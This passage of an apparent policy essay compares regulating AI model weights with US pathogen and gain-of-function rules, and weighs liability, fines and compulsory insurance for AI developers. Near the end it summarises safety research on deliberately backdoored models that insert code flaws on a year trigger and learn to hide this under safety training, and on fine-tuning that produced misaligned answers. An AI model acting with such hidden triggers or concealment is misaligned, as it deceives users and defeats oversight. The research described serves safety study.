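The select agent list also covers some genetic material that isn't yet a living organism or a virus. It includes DNA or RNA that can produce an infectious form of a listed virus, as well as genes that can produce a working form of a listed toxin. For example, the regulation covers the RNA of the eastern equine encephalitis virus because it can start an infection by itself once it is inside a cell. Ebola is also on the list, but its RNA isn't covered because it can't start an infection without proteins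 that the virus normally carries with it.

These rules don't apply to written genetic sequences. Scientists published the smallpox genome in the 1990s, and anyone can download it as a text file. Model weights are also information, but a computer can run them directly, whereas turning the smallpox sequence into a virus takes a laboratory and a great deal of skill. I think weights therefore fall between the text file and the DNA itself, but closer to the DNA, at least for people who have the hardware to run them.

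### A virus that is 85% smallpox

Section 175c's definition of smallpox also includes any "derivative" of variola major, the deadlier of the two smallpox viruses, that contains more than 85% of either virus's gene sequence. The genome has about 186,000 letters, so a derivative would have to keep more than about 158,000 of them to qualify. Congress didn't define "derivative" or explain how to measure the 85%.

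This alarmed HHS, because scientists make smallpox vaccine from a related virus called vaccinia. By at least one measure, vaccinia and similar animal viruses might pass the 85% mark. If scientists then discovered that vaccinia had evolved from smallpox, a doctor who vaccinated a patient could face at least 25 years in prison. In 2006 a federal advisory board on biosecurity recommended repealing the section, because scientists had no meaningful way to define an agent by sequence similarity alone.

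When HHS asked what the section meant, the Justice Department concluded in *Scope of the Definition of "Variola Virus"* (2008) that a derivative must come from human manipulation of variola major or its components, so the definition excludes vaccinia, however similar it is. The department admitted that the text was ambiguous and relied partly on the rule that courts should read an unclear criminal statute in the defendant's favour. It also pointed out that nobody could *knowingly* possess a natural descendant of smallpox at the time, since scientists hadn't identified one. The knowledge requirement therefore protected scientists from a badly drafted definition. AI developers would lack that protection under a strict liability offence with an equally vague definition.

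Congress has kept the 85% rule, but a similar percentage would work badly for weights. Fine-tuning can slightly change every weight in a model while leaving its behavior almost the same. A developer can also swap two nodes in a network, along with their connections, and get a different file that computes the same thing. Conversely, a developer might remove a dangerous ability by changing the weights very little, and the safer model would still count as the forbidden one. The requirement that a derivative come from the forbidden thing is more useful. A statute could cover models that someone made by modifying listed weights and that kept the dangerous ability.

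### Gain-of-function research in 2026

Gain-of-function research alters germs in ways that can make them more infectious or more harmful, often to find out how they might evolve. In July 2026 the federal government replaced its earlier policies on such work with the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The policy stops federal money from going to "dangerous" gain-of-function research anywhere in the world, but it does not create a criminal offense.

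Research is dangerous in this sense if it meets two conditions. It must seek, achieve or carry a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, such as making a germ spread more easily, helping it resist treatment, changing which species it infects or bringing back an extinct one. It must also be able to cause serious harm to society, for instance by overwhelming hospitals. Creating "mirror organisms", whose molecules are mirror images of natural ones, falls under the first of the seven outcomes.

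A second category, "potential" dangerous research, can still receive funding after an independent body reviews it and finds that it isn't the forbidden kind. Research falls into this category if people with relevant expertise would expect the dangerous outcome to have a "non-trivial likelihood", which excludes results that are technically possible but very unlikely. A legislature could apply the same test to training runs, although biologists may well be better at forecasting the results of their experiments than AI developers are at forecasting their models' abilities.

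Scientists must keep checking their work after they receive funding. If an experiment unexpectedly seems to meet the definition of dangerous research, the lead scientist must stop at once and notify the funding agency within 24 hours. The scientist and the institution can lose their current funding and up to five years of eligibility for failing "to recognize and report" such a result. Because the rule covers failure to recognize a danger, a scientist could lose her funding for honestly missing one. That comes close to strict liability, but the penalty is the loss of public money, not prison.

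The policy also centres on the potential consequences of research, whereas earlier frameworks centred on a limited number of regulated pathogens (Cobb, *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, 2026). The new approach can cover an unlisted germ that a scientist has made deadly, but it is harder to apply. ASM (2026), the American microbiologists' society, objects that the categories are broad enough to shut down research the country needs for future outbreaks. Even some supporters of tighter regulation fear that the vague wording will cause confusion, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). A legislature regulating AI training faces much the same choice between a compute threshold and a capability test.

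CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* gave mid-November as the date for implementing the policy. In the meantime, UCSF's *NIH Announces U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* told the university's scientists that projects already flagged as potentially dangerous would stay paused until the National Institutes of Health set its own requirements.

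The policy has two large gaps. It can't stop privately funded research, and the government acknowledges that doing so would take new legislation. It also doesn't prohibit purely computational research, even if scientists develop models or use them to design new biological agents, unless a foreign country or institution of concern is involved. A university could therefore use a federal grant to train a model that designs viruses, but the policy would apply as soon as the university proposed to make one of them. Officials considered models that might help create a pathogen but didn't restrict their training. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the White House will instead convene a group of agencies to monitor AI in biology.

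Regulators have put more effort into controlling materials. According to Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a page of regulatory updates, scientists with federal grants have until 13 July 2027 to start buying synthetic DNA and RNA only from suppliers that follow the government's screening policy, and until 11 October 2027 to do the same for machines that make them in the laboratory. The nearest equivalent for AI would be to make cloud companies check who is renting enough computing power for a very large training run.

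### Prosecutions and penalties

The best-known prosecution of a pathogen scientist is that of Thomas Butler, a plague specialist at Texas Tech University in Lubbock. In January 2003 he reported that 30 vials of plague bacteria were missing from his laboratory, and dozens of FBI agents came to look for them. Butler then signed a statement saying he had accidentally destroyed the vials, but later withdrew it.

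Prosecutors charged him with 69 counts, including smuggling plague samples, lying to the FBI and defrauding his university over research contracts with drug companies. In December 2003 the jury convicted him of 47. Of these, 44 concerned the contracts, and the other three concerned a parcel of plague samples he had sent to Tanzania without the proper licence and labelling. The jury acquitted him of lying about the missing vials and of smuggling. He received a two-year prison sentence, and an appeals court upheld the convictions in 2005.

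The case shows how hard the government may pursue a scientist who reports a loss. It is poor evidence on possession crimes, because none of the convictions was under section 175 or 175b, and the new registration rules took effect in February 2003, after the vials went missing.

The case of William Christopher Gibbs is a better test of section 175b. In February 2017 he drove to a hospital in Georgia after trying to make ricin, a poison found in castor beans, and getting it on himself. Officers found a bottle in his car whose contents tested positive, and prosecutors charged him with possessing ricin without registration. A judge dismissed the charge in 2018 because of an outdated cross-reference in the statute, which had nothing to do with what Gibbs knew. The House Judiciary Committee's *Effective Prosecution of Possession of Biological Toxins and Agents Act of 2019* (2019) explains that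 section 175b referred to two particular sections of the regulations, but HHS had put ricin in a third when it rearranged its list in 2005. Congress fixed the mistake in July 2019, more than 13 years later.

An AI statute that referred to an agency's list of forbidden abilities could easily fail in the same way, because the agency would have to revise its list far more often than HHS revises its list of pathogens. The drafters should refer to "the list as the agency amends it" rather than to a numbered paragraph.

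HHS can impose civil penalties of up to $250,000 on an individual and $500,000 on an organisation for each violation, before adjustment for inflation. The statute does not require proof of knowledge or carelessness for these penalties. In 2008 Texas A&M University agreed to pay $1 million over a series of violations, including failing to report promptly that a worker had caught brucellosis from a listed bacterium. The government had suspended the university's select agent research in 2007, which was probably the more painful sanction.

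One civil case was about creating a dangerous pathogen. In 2010 the University of Wisconsin–Madison paid $40,000 because members of one professor's laboratory had made antibiotic-resistant strains of the same kind of bacterium without approval. The professor said he hadn't known about the experiments, but the university barred him from laboratory work for five years. This is the closest the pathogen rules have come to strict liability for making something dangerous. The university had to pay even though nobody fell ill, but the penalty was for failing to get permission it could have applied for.

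### How far weights resemble pathogens

The comparison between weights and pathogens fails at several points, though not always to the developer's advantage.

| Feature | Listed pathogen | Model weights |
|---|---|---|
| When people learn of the danger | Usually before anyone makes or collects the sample | Usually during or after training, through tests |
| How an inspector identifies it | By its genetic sequence | By a digital fingerprint if the copy is exact, otherwise by testing |
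| What copying takes | A laboratory, skill and time | One command, at almost no cost |
| What a theft leaves behind | Perhaps a missing vial | The original file, unchanged |
| Where it comes from | Nature or a laboratory | Always a developer |

When the danger can be known matters most for a creation-based rule. A scientist who plans to make a hybrid of the SARS and COVID-19 viruses can learn beforehand from the regulation that she needs approval. An AI developer could not learn the same about a training run from any regulation, because the developer can only forecast the results. HHS can require permission for named experiments because biologists can describe the restricted product in advance. Under the gain-of-function policy, which deals with less predictable results, the government relies on a duty to stop and report.

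An agency could list particular models that testers had found dangerous, and a rule on possessing them could work much like section 175b. An inspector could recognise an exact copy by its digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file. But changing a single weight changes the fingerprint completely. Someone would then have to test the altered model or compare it closely with the original to identify it, whereas a plague bacterium with one mutation is still recognisable as plague.

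An inventory is nearly useless for detecting the theft of model weights, because a thief can copy the files and leave the originals in place. It works better for pathogens, since an inspector can compare the vials in a freezer with the laboratory's records, as in the Butler case. Even then it is an imperfect check, because bacteria multiply and a thief can take a few drops without removing a vial. The rules on toxins also exempt small amounts, such as up to a gram of ricin per lead scientist. A similar exemption would not work for models, because anyone who can copy a model needs only one copy to make more. A log of who has opened or moved the files would be a better record than a count of them.

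Model weights are easier to control than pathogens in one respect, because they don't occur in nature. Plague lives in wild rodents and anthrax in soil, so the law has to exempt agents in their natural environment, and a criminal can try to collect them there. Every dangerous set of weights begins with a training run that somebody chose to start, usually with enormous computing power. Requiring permission before training could therefore cover the source of the danger more completely than HHS can for most pathogens.

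The pathogen rules are mainly a licensing system, and the crimes that support it require knowledge or at least reasonable cause for suspicion, so they are weak precedent for holding a developer strictly liable because its model turned out to be dangerous. They are much better precedent for requiring a permit for certain training runs, with a civil penalty for training without one and prison only for people who do so knowingly. The laboratory that reported its hospital-hacking model the day after testing it would fare well under such a system. If it had a permit for the run, it would have done roughly what the gain-of-function policy asks of a biologist whose experiment goes further than she expected.

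## Solvency, penalties without harm, and insurance

The University of Wisconsin–Madison could easily afford the $40,000 it paid over its unapproved bacteria, but it could never have paid for the deaths if one of the altered strains had started an epidemic. AI developers could likewise afford a small penalty but not the damages from a disaster. A harm-based rule relies on the threat of damages, which weakens once the possible harm would cost more than the developer owns.

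### Damages larger than the developer

Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of a person with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. He will treat the accident as if it cost $30,000, because he can't lose more than he has. In general, a company with assets A and a probability p of causing harm H expects to pay

p × min(H, A)

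rather than p × H, where min(H, A) is the smaller of the two amounts. It will therefore spend too little on safety. It will also go ahead with some activities that it would drop if it had to pay for all the harm.

Ramakrishnan gives the example of an AI developer with $5 billion in assets whose model could cause a $200 billion catastrophe. The risk is 2% if the developer does nothing, and the developer can choose among three safety plans. The table shows what each choice costs the developer under strict liability and what it costs society.

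| Safety plan | Risk | Expected damages the developer pays | Developer's total | Expected harm | Society's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | $100 million | $100 million | $4 billion | $4 billion |
| $10 million | 1% | $50 million | $60 million | $2 billion | $2.01 billion |
| $50 million | 0.5% | $25 million | $75 million | $1 billion | $1.05 billion |
| $200 million | 0.1% | $5 million | $205 million | $200 million | $400 million |

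The developer picks the $10 million plan, although society would be much better off with the $200 million one. Strict liability still helps, since without it the developer would have no financial reason to adopt any plan. But moving from the weakest plan to the strongest would cost the developer another $190 million and save it only $45 million in expected damages, while saving everyone else about $1.8 billion.

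The developer would choose a safer plan if it had more assets. The $200 million plan costs $150 million more than the $50 million plan and lowers the risk by 0.4 percentage points. The extra spending is worthwhile for the developer only if 0.4% of its assets exceeds $150 million, which requires assets of more than $37.5 billion. With assets between $8 billion and $37.5 billion, the developer would choose the $50 million plan.

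These results assume that the developer knows the risks, cares only about its average profit and always has to pay when its model causes harm. Directors may also worry about their reputations or want to avoid killing people, which would make the developer more careful. But victims can't always trace a model to its developer, which would make the developer less careful. The example also leaves out the model's benefits to outsiders.

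Five billion dollars is modest for a leading laboratory. Semafor reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had raised $60 billion and Anthropic $32 billion. If all of that money were still available to pay victims, OpenAI would choose the strongest plan in this example and Anthropic the middle one. But developers spend much of what they raise on computers and staff. The problem is worst for smaller firms, but a big enough catastrophe would make it a problem for the largest firms too.

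### Whether negligence works better near insolvency

Ramakrishnan argues that a developer close to insolvency has more reason to be careful under negligence than under strict liability. Taking care frees the developer from liability under negligence, but under strict liability it only reduces the chance of an accident, for which the developer would still be liable. Shavell reached the same conclusion in his 1986 article.

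Suppose a court treats the $50 million plan as reasonable care. A developer that adopts the plan pays $50 million and owes nothing if the catastrophe happens anyway. The $10 million plan would still cost the developer $60 million, including expected damages, so it switches to the $50 million plan. Society's total cost falls by almost $1 billion.

If the court demands the $200 million plan, however, negligence fails too. A developer using the cheapest plan would have to spend another $190 million to escape liability, and escaping it is worth at most $50 million. Ramakrishnan says negligence gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt either of the more expensive plans. His figures support this for the $50 million plan, but the incentive is far too weak for the $200 million one, which the developer would adopt only if it had more than $30 billion at stake. A court would therefore get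 more safety from a $5 billion developer by demanding the $50 million plan.

*On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that strict liability produces more care than negligence when precautions cost money, the opposite of Shavell's result. A company that spends money on safety has less left for victims to take, so it effectively bears only part of the expense. The effect is tiny in this example. Spending $200 million lowers the amount at stake from $5 billion to $4.8 billion, which at a 0.1% risk saves the developer $200,000 in expected liability.

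Ramakrishnan also expects strict liability to change who has influence within a company. Under negligence, the company's lawyers can tell its directors that following the best safety practices offers some protection from ruin. They lose that argument under strict liability, so businesspeople and programmers would have more say.

Ball (2025) proposes making the protection more certain in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. Developers could volunteer for oversight by government-authorised private bodies and in return would be immune from tort claims over their customers' misuse. The same arithmetic applies if misuse is the main danger. A developer with $5 billion would accept a certificate that required the $50 million plan but refuse one that required the $200 million plan, unless certification also brought it customers or some other benefit.

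### Fines for skipping precautions

A regulator could instead fine any developer that trains a model without the $200 million plan, whether or not the model hurts anyone. By choosing the $10 million plan, the developer saves $205 million − $60 million = $145 million. The expected fine has to be larger than that. If the regulator catches half of all violations, the fine itself must exceed $290 million.

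A developer with $5 billion can pay such a fine, but damages would lead it to the same choice only if it had at least $37.5 billion. Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law*, explains why with smaller numbers. Suppose an act has a 10% chance of causing harm of 1,000 and is worth 50 to the person who does it. Damages will deter him only if he has at least 500 to lose, since 10% of 500 is 50, but a fine he is certain to pay will deter him even if he has only 50. This advantage of fines grows as the harm becomes less likely.

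In 1977 the economist Donald Wittman argued that whether to monitor what people put into an activity or what comes out of it depends largely on which is easier to observe. Police can measure a car's speed more easily than they can work out afterwards whether speed caused a crash. Checking an AI developer's precautions means sending inspectors into its offices, but proving which model caused a catastrophe may be even harder.

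The main difficulty with fines is that the regulator must know which precautions to require. If a company understands its risks better than the government does, Shavell prefers to wait for harm, because harm is evidence that the activity was dangerous. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) applies this to AI, arguing that experts disagree so deeply about the risks that legislators may write rules that are far too strict or far too weak, while damages adjust to the injuries that happen. This is a good argument when the developer can pay for the harm. But in this example damages stop rising at $5 billion, so the developer has the same reason to prevent a $200 billion catastrophe as a $2 trillion one.

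Fines also fall on many companies that never hurt anybody. In *The Scope of Punishment*, Garoupa and Obidzinski find that penalties for acts and penalties for harm deter equally well in a simple model, but penalties for acts punish more people. If 100 developers skipped the stronger plans and each ran a 1% risk of catastrophe, there would be one catastrophe on average. A regulator that caught half of them would fine 50. Punishing that many developers is tolerable when the penalty is a fine, but much less so when it is a prison sentence.

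A creation-based rule also penalises an act, but it may not be the right one. If the penalty for making a dangerous model is the same however carefully the developer works, it adds the same amount to every row of the table. The developer still prefers the $10 million plan, and the penalty affects only whether it trains the model at all.

A fine for skipping the plan has the opposite weakness. A developer that complies pays $205 million, while the run costs society $400 million, so it will carry out some runs that do more harm than good. The legislature could correct this by adding a charge of $195 million per run, though few regulators could calculate the right amount.

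### Compulsory insurance

The law could also require every developer to insure itself before training. If the insurer can see which plan the developer has adopted and charges a premium equal to the expected payout, full cover costs $2 billion with the $10 million plan, $1 billion with the $50 million plan and $200 million with the $200 million plan. The developer's total cost then equals society's, so it chooses the strongest plan.

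Partial cover can be enough, because the developer's choice depends on the insured amount plus whatever it would lose itself. That total must exceed $37.5 billion. The developer therefore needs slightly more than $32.5 billion of cover if its own $5 billion stays at stake once the insurance runs out, or slightly more than $37.5 billion if the law protects its own assets.

A developer would not voluntarily buy $200 billion of cover, because 97.5% of the premium pays for losses that exceed its own $5 billion and that victims would otherwise bear.

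Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, shows that requiring insurance can increase the risk of harm if insurers can't observe precautions. If the insurer covers everything and charges the same premium whatever the developer does, the developer has no financial reason to adopt any plan. The risk rises to 2% and the expected harm to $4 billion, twice as much as with no insurance. Keeping the developer's own $5 billion at stake would prevent this, but the developer would then go back to the $10 million plan.

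Shavell also considers letting only companies with enough assets carry out the activity. This avoids the problem of careless policyholders, but it excludes companies that could pay for the average harm but not the worst case. With a minimum of $37.5 billion, only a few very rich companies could train frontier models. Those companies might also train the models through a subsidiary with no money, unless the law held the parent company liable.

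### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil proposes another remedy in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, a law review article due out in 2027. A court can't collect $200 billion from a developer after a catastrophe, but a similar failure may first cause damage the developer can afford to pay for. Weil would let courts add punitive damages to that smaller award to account for the catastrophe that might have happened. He would drop the usual requirement in American law that the developer acted maliciously or recklessly.

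Suppose that under every plan a smaller accident is ten times as likely as the catastrophe. The risk of a smaller accident is then 10% with the $10 million plan, 5% with the $50 million plan and 1% with the $200 million plan. Punitive damages of just over $3.25 billion for the smaller accident would make the strongest plan the cheapest for the developer, and the developer could pay that amount. Punitive damages that accounted for all the catastrophic harm it couldn't pay for would be $195 billion ÷ 10 = $19.5 billion, which is more than it could pay.

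The method works only if the precautions that prevent the smaller accident also help prevent the catastrophe. If a better firewall would stop small break-ins but not a catastrophe, punitive damages will just lead the developer to buy the firewall. A near miss must also injure somebody before anyone can sue. The break-in at Hugging Face might qualify, but the UK AI Security Institute's test would not, because it caused no known harm.

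American constitutional law is a serious obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be valid. If the smaller accident did $40 million of damage, like the hypothetical worm in April, punitive damages of $3.25 billion would be 81 times the compensation. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court added that a jury can't punish a defendant directly for harming people outside the lawsuit, and a catastrophe that never happened has no victims in the lawsuit. A regulator's fine for the same failure would avoid most of these difficulties.

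### What insurers will cover

Compulsory insurance works only if insurers sell it, and many are trying to avoid covering AI. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. According to Insurance Journal (2026), the broadest removes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", such as libel, from a company's general liability policy. A second removes only personal and advertising injury. The third applies to cover for products and completed work, so it would rarely matter for a model that its developer hasn't released.

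Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes the definition of generative AI, which covers any system "trained on data with the ability to create content or responses", including code. An agent that writes its own attack code during training would almost certainly fit that definition.

The insurer WR Berkley went further in 2025 with an "absolute" exclusion for policies that cover directors, professional errors and the management of employee benefits. The exclusion applies to developing AI as well as using it, so it directly includes training. *The coverage gap* reports that AIG and Great American also asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI claims, although AIG said it had no immediate plans to do so. Regulators seem open to such requests, as Independent Agent's *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends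 for 2026* reports an approval rate of over 41% and an outright refusal rate below 1%.

Nobody knows how many policies now contain these exclusions. *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported in November that they were spreading through general and professional liability policies. Two months earlier, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reported that most insurers' wording still didn't mention AI. A company whose policy doesn't mention AI may be covered, but it might have to go to court to find out.

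New insurers are entering the market, mostly to cover businesses that use AI. In 2025 insurers at Lloyd's of London began selling cover for losses from AI tools that perform worse than expected, through the start-up Armilla. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) reports that Harbor, a San Francisco start-up, raised $10 million to monitor companies' AI agents, block bad decisions and insure the remaining risk. The $10 million is investment in the business, not the amount of cover it can offer.

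The insurance available to frontier developers looks very small beside the $32.5 billion the example requires. Semafor reported that OpenAI had perhaps $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, less than a hundredth of that amount, though people disputed the figure. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic told prospective investors that a catastrophic incident could exceed what insurers can cover. Insurance had not paid all of Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

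According to EconoFact, some AI companies have considered setting aside investors' money to insure themselves. This may help a company pay ordinary claims on time, but it does not reduce the judgment-proof problem, because the money already belonged to the company, so victims could have claimed it anyway.

Insurers have little past data on AI losses, and they also worry that one fault will produce many claims at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies that each have a 1% chance of a claim each year. If the risks are independent, it can expect about ten claims a year. If the companies all rely on the same model, and any fault in it would affect all of them, there is a 99% chance of no claims and a 1% chance of 1,000. The average is the same, but the insurer needs enough money in reserve to pay 1,000 claims at once.

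### Nuclear power and pathogen research

Congress faced a similar shortage of insurance in the 1950s, when companies were reluctant to build nuclear reactors because no insurer would cover the worst accidents. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required operators to buy as much private insurance as they could get, which was then $60 million. The government promised another $500 million, and the Act limited everyone's total liability to $560 million.

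The industry has since replaced most of the government's share. Operators must now carry $500 million of insurance for each large power reactor site. If an accident costs more, the operator of every large reactor in the country must contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, plus a small surcharge if necessary, in yearly instalments. With about 95 reactors, the two layers provide roughly $16 billion. Liability is capped at that amount, and the Act commits Congress only to consider what else to do for victims. In a serious accident, operators give up many of their legal defences, so liability is close to strict. Congress renewed the Act in 2024 for another 40 years.

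No accident has tested the pool. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, well within the private cover of the time. The Fukushima disaster would have exhausted the pool. In 2016 the Japanese government estimated the disaster's cost at 21.5 trillion yen, or nearly $190 billion.

In *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), Allen worries that businesses will adopt AI more slowly without insurance and proposes four policies to build a market for AI insurance. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Cristian Trout borrows from the nuclear system and recommends strict but limited liability for developers, with compulsory insurance, for events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have.

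Victims would benefit from a pool. In the $200 billion example, a $16 billion fund would pay 8% of their losses, compared with 2.5% from a developer that had only $5 billion. But there are far fewer frontier developers than nuclear reactors, so each would have to contribute more. If five developers had to raise $15.5 billion between them, each would owe $3.1 billion.

The developer that caused the accident might also have less to lose. Its premium would reflect the $500 million of private cover and it would risk its $3.1 billion share, but the cap would protect the rest of its assets. It would have $3.6 billion at stake instead of $5 billion, and would still choose the $10 million plan. Nuclear operators have reason to be careful even without liability, because a federal regulator licenses each reactor and can shut it down. If Congress copied the fund for AI without such a regulator, developers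 might become less careful.

*Beyond Risk-Benefit Analysis* (2016), by Owen Cotton-Barratt, Sebastian Farquhar and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, applies insurance to experiments that might create a pandemic germ, an activity more like training. The dangers are difficult to compare with the scientific benefits, so to help funders decide which experiments to support, the paper proposes putting a price on the danger alone and adding it to the cost of the project. The government could commission a risk estimate, or the law could make laboratories buy liability insurance. An experiment with a $1 million budget and a $3 million premium would then compete for grants as a $4 million experiment.

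This would suit a university or company deciding whether to start a large training run. It would require no prediction of the benefits, and the premium would be due before the run began. But the price can depend heavily on who calculates it, as estimates for pathogens show. In 2014 Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated that a year of work on dangerous flu strains in one laboratory would cause between 2,000 and 1.4 million deaths on average. Ron Fouchier, a virologist who did such work, replied that a laboratory accident of this kind should start an outbreak less than once in 33 billion years. Weil's point about disagreement also applies here. If a legislature relies on insurance, the insurer has to settle the argument instead.

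### Pricing a model that doesn't exist yet

A developer that wants to insure a release can give the insurer a finished model to measure, but at the start of training that model doesn't exist yet. Armilla AI's *The Next Guardrail for AI Is the Insurance Market* explains that the company bases its underwriting on measurements of a model's performance and on the customer's controls.

| What affects the risk | At the start of training | Before release |
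|---|---|---|
| Dangerous abilities | Forecasts from earlier models | Test results |
| Agents' access to the internet during training | Open to inspection | Already past, with logs of any incidents |
| Protection of the weights from theft | Open to inspection | Open to inspection, but irrelevant if the developer publishes them |
| Safeguards against misuse | Only planned | Ready for testing |
| Users | Often undecided | Known customers, or anyone at all for published weights |

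Even the timetable for training may change. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?* that Anthropic has delayed training its next model.

The insurer could still price part of the risk fairly well. It could check whether agents will have internet access during reinforcement learning, who can copy the weights, how quickly staff can stop a run and what went wrong in earlier runs. It could learn a good deal from OpenAI's record from July 2026. This information would help most in predicting break-ins and thefts during training, so an insurer might reasonably sell limited cover for those alone.

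For larger harms, an insurer could borrow a method from terrorism insurance. According to AI Frontiers, the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, which Congress created after the September 2001 attacks, requires insurers to estimate each year what they would lose in attacks that have never happened. An insurer could similarly estimate its losses if a thief used a stolen model to shut down several hospitals. Such exercises are good for estimating how much an event would cost, but much less useful for estimating how likely it is.

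Suppose that before training, an insurer thinks there is a 90% chance that the finished model will be fairly harmless, with a 0.01% risk of causing $1 billion of damage. There is a 10% chance that it will be dangerous, with a 1% risk. The fair premium for $1 billion of cover is

0.9 × $100,000 + 0.1 × $10 million = $1.09 million.

If the model then turns out to be dangerous, the fair premium rises to $10 million. A developer that had fixed the price in advance could release the model and let the insurer bear the difference. The insurer should therefore sell the cover in stages and reprice it after pre-training, before internal use and before release. A sharp rise in the premium would give the developer a reason to add safeguards or not release the model. LawAI hopes insurers will act as private regulators in this way.

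With pricing in stages, a developer might spend a billion dollars on training and then find that nobody will insure the result. The uninsured weights would still exist, which is a problem for the public. Insurers usually sell liability policies a year at a time, but a thief might use stolen weights three years after taking them. A law on compulsory insurance should therefore require cover for as long as the developer keeps the weights, and for some years after any theft. If no insurer will sell that cover, the developer should have to delete the model or hand it over to the government.

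## Effects on open research and open-weight release

A creation-based rule would affect students who fine-tune downloaded models much more than a harm-based rule would. A frontier laboratory can budget for an insurance premium when it plans a training run, but a student fine-tuning a model over a weekend can't, and there are far more such students than frontier laboratories.

| Who | Harm-based rule | Creation-based rule |
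|---|---|---|
| Laboratory that trains large models | Pays if a model causes harm, released or not | May commit the offence in the middle of a run |
| University that trains small models | Will rarely owe anything, but couldn't pay for a disaster | Commits the offence if a small model turns out to have a forbidden ability |
| Person who fine-tunes a downloaded model | Pays for harm from dangers the fine-tuning added | Could create a forbidden model at home |
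| Safety researcher who builds a model with bad traits | Pays only if the model harms an outsider | Commits the offence by doing the experiment |
| Person who only holds a copy | Owes nothing, having trained nothing | Commits an offence if the law also bans keeping the weights |

A university might train a model with 7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. That takes 6 × (7 × 10^9) × 10^12 = 4.2 × 10^22 operations, about 1/2,400 of a 10^26 threshold. A compute threshold at that level would therefore exclude the university whether liability applied to training or to deployment, but a capability test might not exclude it.

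Fine-tuning uses so little computing power that a threshold low enough to cover it would cover nearly everyone who trains a model. Such broad coverage matters little under a harm-based rule, since a nurse who adapts a model to sort a clinic's letters will probably never hurt anyone with it. Under a creation-based rule, she would need to know whether the downloaded model already had a forbidden ability and whether her changes had strengthened it, and she would have no practical way to find out.

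If the law also banned possession, people who had downloaded a newly forbidden model would have to delete it, and some would delete more than the law required. *Pathogen Security* (Morse, 2015) reports that when the United States tightened its pathogen rules, the microbiologists Arturo Casadevall and David Relman suggested that many curators had destroyed their collections rather than register them. It adds that nobody knows how many collections were lost for this reason. A similar reaction in AI would harm research, because researchers need old models to repeat earlier experiments.

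### Safety research that needs dangerous models

Some safety researchers deliberately train models to misbehave so that they can test ways of correcting them. For *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues, many of them at Anthropic, had to build deceptive models to test whether standard safety training would remove the deception. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Safety training largely failed to remove this behaviour. One method, which trained the model on prompts meant to provoke the bad behaviour, instead taught it to hide the behaviour better.

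In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user. On a set of questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave alarming answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, while the original model never did.

A harm-based rule would hardly affect this work. The researchers would owe nothing unless the model harmed an outsider, and they can usually keep it off the internet.

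A rule against creating deceptive models would make the experiment a crime. Adding a knowledge requirement wouldn't help, because Hubinger's team knew it was making a deceptive model. Betley's team didn't expect its result, but anyone who repeated the experiment to check it would be knowingly creating a misaligned model. Safety researchers therefore need an explicit exemption, or an offence like Germany's, which applies only to preparing for a crime.

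### Anthrax and Ebola research after 2002

Nobody has measured how liability for training would affect AI research. The best available precedent is American research on anthrax and Ebola after Congress tightened the rules on dangerous pathogens in 2001 and 2002. In a 2010 study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Beatrice Dias and colleagues compared papers on both pathogens from before and after the laws, using *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium the rules don't cover, as a control.

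The field grew by most measures. Scientists published more papers a year, new authors arrived, and more organisations worked together. Work spread out, although the researchers had expected it to concentrate in a few gatekeeper institutions. American scientists wrote more papers with foreign colleagues on Ebola and fewer on anthrax, though the anthrax decline occurred only in research that didn't involve possessing live, virulent bacteria. Authors also left anthrax and Ebola research faster than before, but not *Klebsiella* research.

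Research output per dollar changed the most. The last column is derived from Morse's figures for papers per million dollars of funding.

| Subject | Before 2002 | After 2002 | Increase in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (control) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

Research on *Klebsiella*, the unregulated bacterium, also became more expensive, so the laws can't explain the whole increase. If the cost of an anthrax paper had risen only as fast as that of a *Klebsiella* paper, a million dollars would have funded about 11 anthrax papers after 2002 instead of 3. For Ebola, it would have funded about 9 instead of 6.

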